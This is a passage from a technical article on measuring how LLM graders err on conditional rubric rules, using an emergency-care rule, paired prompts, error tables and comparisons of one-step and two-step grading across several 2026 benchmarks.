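The grader is another source of error. For most rules that need interpretation, GPT-4o judged whether a reply had followed them, and for conditional rules the evaluation first checked whether the condition held. If that check wrongly found that a rule applied, the benchmark would record a failure even though the model had rightly ignored the rule. The model would then obey the rule once its condition was deleted, and the failure would be wrongly attributed to the model instead of the grader.

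The same edit works on a grader. The tester keeps the prompt and the reply and changes the criterion from "If the user describes signs of a medical emergency, the reply tells them to seek emergency care now" to "The reply tells the user to seek emergency care now". The correct verdict is the same under both wordings for prompt A, where the condition holds. If the grader passes the calm reply under the original wording and fails it under the shorter one, the condition caused the mistake.

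This also solves the problem of the grader that marked 19% of unmet rules as met, either by silently setting the rule aside (at rate *u*) or by giving a false pass (at rate *p*). With the condition deleted there is nothing to set aside, so the share that the grader still marks as met is an estimate of *p*. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the other rate:

*u* = (share marked met with the condition − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

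If the grader marks 19% as met with the condition and 10% without it, then *u* is 0.09/0.90, or 10%, and both halves of the rule need attention. If the share stays at 19% without the condition, *u* is zero, and a clearer definition of "emergency" won't help. The calculation assumes that deleting the condition doesn't change how the grader reads the reply, and it works only for items where the rule applies and the reply breaks it.

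### Changing one fact in the prompt

To measure over-application, the tester can keep the rule and the reply the same and change one fact in the user's message. Deleting the rule's condition can't reveal over-application, because the rule then applies to every case.

For the emergency rule, one message could read "My chest has been sore since I lifted weights yesterday, and it hurts when I press on it." The other keeps the first half and ends "and now the pain is spreading to my left arm and I'm sweating." Both get the same calm reply, which suggests rest and a warm bath. The rule doesn't apply to the first message and the reply breaks it in the second, so the pair of verdicts points to the error:

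| Verdict on the harmless message | Verdict on the emergency | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Not met | Both correct |
| Not applicable | Not applicable | Under-application |
| Not met | Not met | Over-application |
| Not applicable | Met | False pass |
| Not met | Not applicable | Both kinds of applicability error |

Separate labels would classify each of these verdicts the same way, but the pair has the advantage that only one fact changes. A grader that applies the rule to only one of the messages must be responding to that fact. With unrelated prompts, it might be responding to their length, their subject or the tone of the replies.

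Both halves of the pair use the same calm reply, so the pair doesn't test the effect of the reply's tone. The tester therefore also pairs each message with the urgent reply, which makes four items. A grader that decides from the reply alone gets two of the four right, but its verdicts never change when the user's message does.

To find where a grader's verdict changes, the tester can start with a message that mentions "chest tightness" and add one detail at a time, such as the user's age, then sweating, then pain in the arm. Two graders that agree on prompts A and B may switch at different points, and the rule's author can then say which point is right. For prompt C, this is more useful than an error rate, which can't be calculated because that prompt has no agreed label.

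Paired items are hard to write because the changed fact may make the reply nonsensical, and an edit meant to change only the condition may also change what counts as a good answer. Someone has to relabel both versions after the edit. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a model produce 282 reworded or rearranged replies that were supposed to leave every verdict unchanged. Human reviewers kept 201. Most of the rejected ones came from replies too tightly constrained to allow a meaningful change.

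They wanted to see whether judges would change a verdict when nothing relevant had changed, which is the reverse of the paired test. Paired prompts need that measurement too. If a grader changes its verdict on 8% of items when the tester alters only the user's name, and on 30% of the emergency pairs, then instability accounts for some of that 30%. Lee and colleagues also ran each judge five times on identical items with some randomness switched on, which gives a second estimate of the same noise.

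Their benchmark can't measure applicability errors, because its labels are "yes", "partial" and "no". Some of its 653 constraints may well be conditional, since Qi and colleagues list one of its two source benchmarks as containing conditional constraints. An annotator who thinks one of these constraints doesn't apply has no label for that.

### Changing the reply, or the list of rules

Keeping the prompt fixed and changing the reply isolates errors about whether the rule was met. Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 rules with 500 tasks and had a strong model write two replies to each pair, telling it to follow the rule in one and break it in the other. Four candidate judges then decided whether each reply had followed the rule. They correctly judged 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but only 84.9% to 91.1% of the compliant replies.

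These judges appear to give far more false fails than false passes. GPT-oss-120B, which Canaverde and colleagues chose as their judge, has a false-fail rate of 11.5%, a false-pass rate of 0.7%, and a *J* of 0.87. But breaking a rule on request is easier than following it, so some replies that were meant to comply may not have. The judges were right to fail any such replies, which would make the measured false-fail rate too high. Canaverde and colleagues checked only a sample of the replies by hand. The measured false-pass rate is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, because a model asked to break a rule will usually do so blatantly, and replies that nearly comply are harder to grade.

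The condition is the same for both replies in a pair, so a grader that misjudges it for one will often misjudge it for the other. With three verdicts, this error is easy to recognize because the grader marks both replies to the same emergency "not applicable". With only two verdicts, the error looks like an ordinary false pass.

Another option is to hold both the prompt and the reply fixed and change which rules are in force. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can build agents for businesses, including one that reviews contracts against company policy. Each of the 50 contracts comes with one of four policy profiles, such as "risk-averse" or "vendor-standard", which determines the rules that apply. The agent must list the violations, and it can keep a separate list, for human review, of clauses that are too ambiguous to decide.

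The largest part of the score, 40%, measures the overlap between the violations the agent reports and the true ones. Reporting a violation of a rule outside the profile (an over-application) lowers this part of the score as much as reporting a violation of a rule in the profile that the contract obeys (a false fail). Since the profile already settles which rules apply, a tester could count the two errors separately with no extra work.

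Each contract has a single profile, so the benchmark doesn't compare the same contract under two sets of rules. A simple extension would be to remove one rule from the profile and run the same contract again. Violations of that rule should then disappear from the report, and the others should stay. A grader that still reports violations of the removed rule is applying a rule that is no longer in force. This tests only whether the grader notices that a rule is on the list, not whether it can tell if a particular clause meets a rule's condition.

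### Counting the errors

With separate labels in hand, the tester can fill in the table and calculate a rate for each kind of error. Suppose the test has 800 items for the emergency rule. In 400 the rule doesn't apply, in 200 it applies and the reply meets it, and in 200 it applies and the reply doesn't. The grader's verdicts are as follows:

| Reference label | Verdict: not applicable | Verdict: met | Verdict: not met | Total |
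|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 320 | 30 | 50 | 400 |
| Met | 20 | 162 | 18 | 200 |
| Not met | 20 | 36 | 144 | 200 |

The grader is right on 626 of the 800 items, or 78%, a figure that gives no idea of what to fix. The separate rates are more informative:

- **Over-application:** 80 of the 400 inapplicable items, or 20%. The grader marks 30 of these "met" (7.5%) and 50 "not met" (12.5%).
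- **Under-application:** 40 of the 400 applicable items, or 10%.
- **False fails:** 18 of the 180 met items that the grader treated as applicable, or 10%.
- **False passes:** 36 of the 180 unmet items that the grader treated as applicable, or 20%.

These are the rates from the worked example on rewards (*f* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1, *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.8), so the table contains everything needed for that calculation. Splitting over-application by verdict is worthwhile because a wrong "not met" lowers the reply's score, while a wrong "met" usually raises it.

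On the 360 items where the rule applied and the grader recognized that it did, the grader got fulfillment wrong on 54, an error rate of 15%. Counting every item where it returned "met" or "not met" would raise the rate to 30% (134 of 440), because that adds 80 over-applications, where the rule didn't apply and neither verdict could have been correct. A developer who relied on the 30% figure would spend time on how the grader reads replies, when the larger problem is how it judges from the user's message whether the rule applies.

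The 360 items leave out 40 that the grader wrongly marked as not applicable, and those may be the hardest. The tester can give the grader these 40 again with the condition deleted from the rule. Every applicable item then has a fulfillment verdict, so the estimate no longer depends on which items the grader skipped.

Error totals can also hide how the errors cluster. Eighty over-applications could be spread across 80 prompts, or they could come from 20 prompts on which the grader treated the rule as applicable for all four replies. The average rate is the same in both cases, but the effect on training differs because errors repeated across every reply to a prompt consistently teach the model the same thing. Grading several replies to each prompt is enough to distinguish the two patterns.

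### Rare conditions

Half of the 800 items above are deliberately emergencies, because a random sample might contain too few to measure either error precisely. If emergencies make up 5% of real prompts, 1,000 random prompts contain about 50. At a true under-application rate of 10%, the grader would miss about 5 of the 50, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4% to 21%. If four in five replies to those emergencies give the right advice, only 10 replies break the rule. If the grader wrongly passed 2 of those 10, the interval for its false-pass rate would run from about 6% to 51%.

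With 400 applicable items, as in the table, 40 misses give an interval of about 7% to 13% if all 400 prompts are different. If the tester instead wrote one good and one bad reply for each of 200 emergencies, the grader's two verdicts on each message both depend on whether it understands that message, so they are not independent and the interval widens toward 7% to 15%.

Separate labeling makes this oversampling practical. Finding 400 emergencies at a rate of 5% requires labeling about 8,000 prompts, but only for step 1, which means reading one short message and answering one question. Judging the reply takes more work, but is needed for only the 800 items in the final set.

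Using a model to find the emergencies is risky if it is the grader being tested or a closely related model. If the grader selects the sample, it will leave out any emergency it fails to recognize, so the measured under-application rate will be zero no matter how many it misses. If a filter is unavoidable, the tester should also have people label a random sample of the prompts it rejected.

Some conditions are too rare to test with natural data. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, 304 of the 823 contributor rules never applied in 8,000 runs. Many of these rules concern work such as phasing out an old feature, but the tasks were all bug fixes. The runs therefore can't show how well those checkers perform, and the only evidence comes from written test cases, an automated review of every checker and the engineers' audit of a sample. Written cases tend to be clear-cut, so they probably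 understate the error rates.

Error rates within a row of the table don't depend on how many items the tester put in that row, so they also apply in everyday use even if the test oversampled some rows, but the totals don't. Suppose the same grader judges replies to 1,000 real prompts, of which 50 are emergencies, and 40 of the emergency replies comply with the rule while 10 break it. The grader returns "not met" for about 7 of the 10 violations, 4 of the 40 compliant replies and 119 of the 950 replies to which the rule doesn't apply. About one in eighteen of its "not met" verdicts is a real violation, compared with 144 of 212 in the test table.

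The share of prompts a rule applies to also affects how many inapplicable items a test needs. By the earlier calculation, a rule that applies to 5% of prompts pulls a model the wrong way, on balance, unless the over-application rate is below about 4.7%. GPT Luna classed 6 of 134 non-emergencies as emergencies, a rate of 4.5%, but the interval runs from about 2% to 9%, so 134 items are too few to tell whether its rate is below the limit. Jev classed none of them as emergencies, which puts its rate below about 3%. HealthBench selected these conversations for being about emergency referral, and both rates may well be lower on messages about sore muscles or recipes.

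Testers should also report how often each verdict occurs. Dang and colleagues compare a one-line commit, to which 6 rules apply and which passes all of them, with a full submission, to which 24 apply and which passes 23. The full submission has the lower compliance rate (96% against 100%), though it did more of what the project wanted. They therefore publish the share of rules that applied next to the share that the agent obeyed. Testers of a grader can likewise report its share of "not applicable" verdicts next to the same share in the reference labels. In the table those are 360 and 400 out of 800, but 120 of the grader's 800 decisions about whether the rule applied were wrong. The totals are close only because 80 over-applications and 40 under-applications partly cancel out.

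Verdicts of "can't tell" need to be recorded separately. The checkers of Dang and colleagues could reach a verdict on only 27% of the applicable contributor rules on code quality, because most of these rules need a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data) or a test run in the full project environment. Dang and colleagues count the undecided rules as applicable but leave them out of the compliance rate. Marking them inapplicable would have made it look as if the rules rarely applied, while marking them as passes would have raised the compliance rate by counting unchecked work as compliant.

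## Whether asking the two questions separately helps

Separate reference labels let a tester see whether a grader misjudges conditions or requirements. A developer can also split the grading into two steps, first checking whether the rule applies and, if it does, then checking whether the reply met it. Qi and colleagues grade AgentIF's conditional rules this way, but they don't compare the method with asking a single question.

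### The emergency rule graded both ways

A one-step grader receives the user's message, the reply and the whole rule, and returns "met", "not met" or "not applicable". In the two-step version, the condition check receives only the message and the question "Does the user describe signs of a medical emergency?" If the answer is yes, the requirement check receives the message and the reply, and determines whether the reply tells the user to seek emergency care now.

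Suppose the calm reply to prompt A explains that chest pain usually comes from a strained muscle. A one-step grader reads this explanation while deciding whether the rule applies. If it accepts the explanation, it leaves the rule out of the score, and the reply gets 5 out of 5 points, or 1.0. When the two questions are asked separately, the condition check isn't given the explanation, so its result can't depend on it. If that check classifies crushing chest pain as an emergency, the requirement check then finds no advice to seek care, and the reply gets 5 out of 10, or 0.5.

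The methods also differ on prompt C. Suppose a grader is unsure about "chest tightness" and would apply the rule half the time, and a training group contains eight urgent and eight calm replies. A one-step grader applies the rule to about four of the calm replies, which score 0.5, and not to the rest, which score 1.0. GRPO then discourages the low-scoring calm replies and encourages the high-scoring ones, though all eight are equally good. A two-step grader decides once for the whole group, so even a wrong decision is the same for every reply. Either all eight calm replies score 0.5, or all sixteen replies score 1.0 and the model learns nothing about emergency advice from the prompt.

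Whether the emergency rule applies depends only on the prompt, so a person can check that decision before training starts. With 2,000 training prompts and 16 replies to each, a single pass produces 32,000 replies but requires only 2,000 decisions about whether the rule applies. At ten seconds each, one person could review those decisions in under six hours. Reviewing 32,000 verdicts at the same speed would take about 89 hours, and the model writes new replies on the next pass.

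The two answers also show whether the rule's condition or its requirement needs work. A developer who wants only this benefit can ask both questions in one call and record the answers in separate fields, as the judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* does with its "covered" field. But the reply is then in the grader's context when it judges whether the rule applies.

### Early mistakes, extra calls and lost context

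If the condition check mistakes crushing chest pain for heartburn, the requirement check never runs, and all 16 replies get full marks on the rule. A one-step grader that makes this mistake independently on 10% of replies would skip the rule for one or two of the 16, and the grades on the others would still train the model in the right direction. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the two-step grader's errors affect every reply to a prompt.

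This concentration helps with over-application, because by the earlier calculation GRPO strengthens the wrong incentive more when the errors vary from reply to reply. With under-application, it leaves a few emergencies entirely ungraded. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in their programmed checkers, where a precondition that is too narrow hides violations.

A developer can limit the effect of a wrong condition decision by running the requirement check on every reply and storing its result, even when the condition check returns no. If a reviewer later overturns the condition decision, a program can recompute the scores without new grading.

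Running every check also loses the main saving in calls, which comes from skipping the second question when a rule doesn't apply. For conditional rules, asking two questions often takes fewer calls than asking one, not twice as many. With 16 replies per prompt, a one-step grader makes 16 calls for each rule. A two-step grader makes one call to check whether the rule applies and 16 more only if it does. That averages 3.3 calls for a rule that applies to one prompt in seven, and 17 for a rule that always applies.

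The objection is stronger for developers who now grade a whole rubric in one call. For a rubric of 12 conditional rules, their grader makes 16 calls per prompt, while a two-step grader that handles each rule separately makes about 39 if each rule applies one time in seven. The cost may rise less than the number of calls, since Rao and Callison-Burch report that sending each criterion as its own request raises the cost far less than the number of requests.

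Splitting a rule can also remove information that a grader needs. Suppose the user with crushing chest pain writes from a hospital waiting room, and the reply tells him to alert the nurse immediately. A requirement check given only the reply could reasonably fail it for not mentioning emergency care, so the check needs the user's message too. The condition check needs the reply for response-side conditions, such as whether the reply uses markdown, so the developer can't settle those once per prompt.

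It is less clear whether the condition check should see the requirement. This choice also arises in *Beyond Similarity* (2026), whose method selects rules for a model to follow rather than grading replies. Its matcher checks whether the task satisfies a rule's condition without being shown the requirement. The comparison method uses the whole rule to judge whether it would plausibly be useful, even if its condition doesn't hold. The two methods can give different answers for sore muscles, because a cautious grader could find advice about emergency care useful for almost any symptom.

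Hiding the requirement prevents the grader from answering "would the advice help?" instead of "does the condition hold?". But it also hides evidence of what the rule's author meant. In the case of the gaping cut on a user's hand, knowing that the rule demands immediate emergency care would help a grader decide how serious an "emergency" has to be. A written definition of the condition would supply the same information more reliably.

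### Judging one criterion at a time

The closest large comparison tested judging whole criteria separately, rather than the two questions within each criterion. Liao and colleagues found that verdicts usually became stricter when a model judged each rule in a separate call, but they did not establish whether the stricter verdicts were more accurate. Pan and colleagues tested accuracy by having two graders judge a sample of RubricEval's cases, either with the whole checklist in one call or with one call per criterion. The table gives the graders' balanced accuracy when they wrote out their reasoning first.

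| Grader | Cases | One criterion per call | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | All | 82.17% | 70.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Easy | 95.72% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard | 63.23% | 59.03% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All | 77.38% | 69.90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Easy | 87.99% | 77.18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 62.80% | 57.61% |

Judging one criterion at a time did better in every row, but part of the gap comes from how the test was built. RubricEval keeps only criteria on which its four labeling models disagreed when they read the whole checklist, so at least one model got each criterion wrong in that format. The labels on the easy cases are the verdicts all four models agreed on when they judged each criterion alone. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score of 95.72% partly measures whether it repeats its own earlier verdicts.

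On the hard cases, where two other models settled the labels, the advantage of grading one criterion at a time shrinks to about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen. It also reverses for some kinds of instruction. On hard compositional instructions, which include conditional branches, GPT-4.1 did better with the whole checklist (56.77% against 51.93%), while Qwen did better one criterion at a time (62.93% against 54.51%). The two formats would probably give the same verdicts on criteria that nobody disputed, so the gap in ordinary grading should be smaller than the table suggests.

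Pan and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels, in which three graders scored the same replies from a small model. When the graders got the whole checklist at once and wrote no reasoning, the three graders' scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they judged one criterion per call and wrote out their reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. The graders agreed more, but they may also have made more of the same mistakes.

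A study from RAND, an American research organization, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work. The simplest puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score. The study measured each method's average distance from experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

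Two of the other methods break the grading into parts. In criteria decomposition, a model turns the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program tunes their weights on artificial examples. This did worse than the single rubric for all five graders on both benchmarks where RAND tried it. With decomposition, GPT-4.1's error rose only from 0.134 to 0.136 on school essays, but from 0.098 to 0.235 on judging whether a model had carried out a harmful request.

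The "list of items" method is closer to RubricEval's. The grader judges one required element per call and gives it 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results. On 48 biology answers, this lowered the error for three smaller models and raised it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell the most, from 0.263 to 0.155, and most of the other differences were well within the margin of error. On records of agents ordering DNA, the method did worse for all five models. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models, unlike larger ones, struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

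The two studies can both be right because RubricEval checks each verdict, while RAND checks the total. Suppose an answer contains six of ten required elements, and a grader misses one that is there and credits one that isn't. Eight of its ten verdicts are right, but its total of six is still correct. More accurate verdicts on individual criteria may therefore not improve the total if the errors were already canceling out.

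The tasks also differ. RubricEval's criteria were separate statements from the start, while RAND used a model to split a scale that experts had applied as a whole. Whether a model complied with a harmful request is close to a yes-or-no question, and dividing it into nine weighted parts, as RAND did, can give partial credit where the experts gave full credit or none.

This last problem shouldn't affect a two-step grader much. The emergency rule's condition and requirement need no weights, because the definitions fix how the two answers combine. But RubricEval's result doesn't apply directly to two-step grading, because a grader that judges the emergency rule in its own call still answers both questions at once. Neither study separated the two questions.

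Both studies used models that are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three 2026 language models in both formats and reached the same main conclusions. Those conclusions compare the models with the cheaper "decision models", so the format may still have changed each model's accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the errors these models share come from unwritten conventions. If so, asking more questions about the same text won't supply those conventions.

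### Telling the judge which rules apply

A search found no experiment that compared one-step and two-step grading on the same conditional criteria. The closest work is *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates whether agents follow step-by-step procedures, such as checking a customer's eligibility before approving a refund. It first works out which obligations the procedure imposes for a particular request, leaving out the branches that don't apply, and then compares them with what the agent did.

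Singh and colleagues wrote 20 requests for each of 10 procedures, giving 200 correct runs. From each run they made six faulty copies, in which the agent skips a step, takes the wrong branch, swaps two steps, adds an action, breaks a standing requirement such as privacy, or returns invalid output. This gives 1,400 cases, 1,200 of them faulty.

GPT-5.4 judged 75.1% of the cases correctly from the record of the agent's actions. It raised no false alarms but missed 29% of the faults. Singh and colleagues then gave it a human-checked list of the obligations that applied to each request. This is equivalent to a two-step grader that makes no mistakes about which obligations apply, and its accuracy was again 75.1%.

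The result is weak evidence against two-step grading. In at least one version of the original prompt, the judge already had a checklist of expected steps, so it may not have had to work out on its own which steps were required. A separate check of whether each step applied could also rule out few steps, because the procedures contained 11.4 steps on average and 10.2 of them applied to a typical request. By contrast, only about a quarter of the contributor rules that Dang and colleagues collected applied to the agents' work.

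The judge's remaining mistakes were mostly about whether obligations were met. Even when given the applicable obligations, GPT-5.4 passed 157 of the 200 runs with a skipped step and 185 of the 200 with swapped steps. Those account for nearly all of the roughly 348 faults it missed, so it must have caught almost every wrong branch. A better condition check can't fix these errors, because the judge already had the obligations that applied.

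Singh and colleagues got better results by having a program, not the judge, make the final comparison. A model listed what the agent had done, without seeing the obligations, and the program matched that list against them. With GPT-5.4 making the list, this method correctly decided whether a case was faulty 98.2% of the time and named the correct type of fault in 90.3% of cases. Calling every case faulty would score 85.7%, so the improvement is real, though the method still relied on obligations that people had checked. It scored perfectly when people had checked both the obligations and the list of actions, but that shows only that the matching program works.

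A direct test of two-step grading would need rules that usually don't apply, with separate labels for condition and requirement. A two-step grader asks about the condition first and hides the reply while doing so, so the test should include a grader that answers both questions in one call to separate these effects. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points in RubricEval's comparison, and a model that reasons before its verdict may already check the condition first. If so, the gain from a separate condition check would have to come mainly from hiding the reply.
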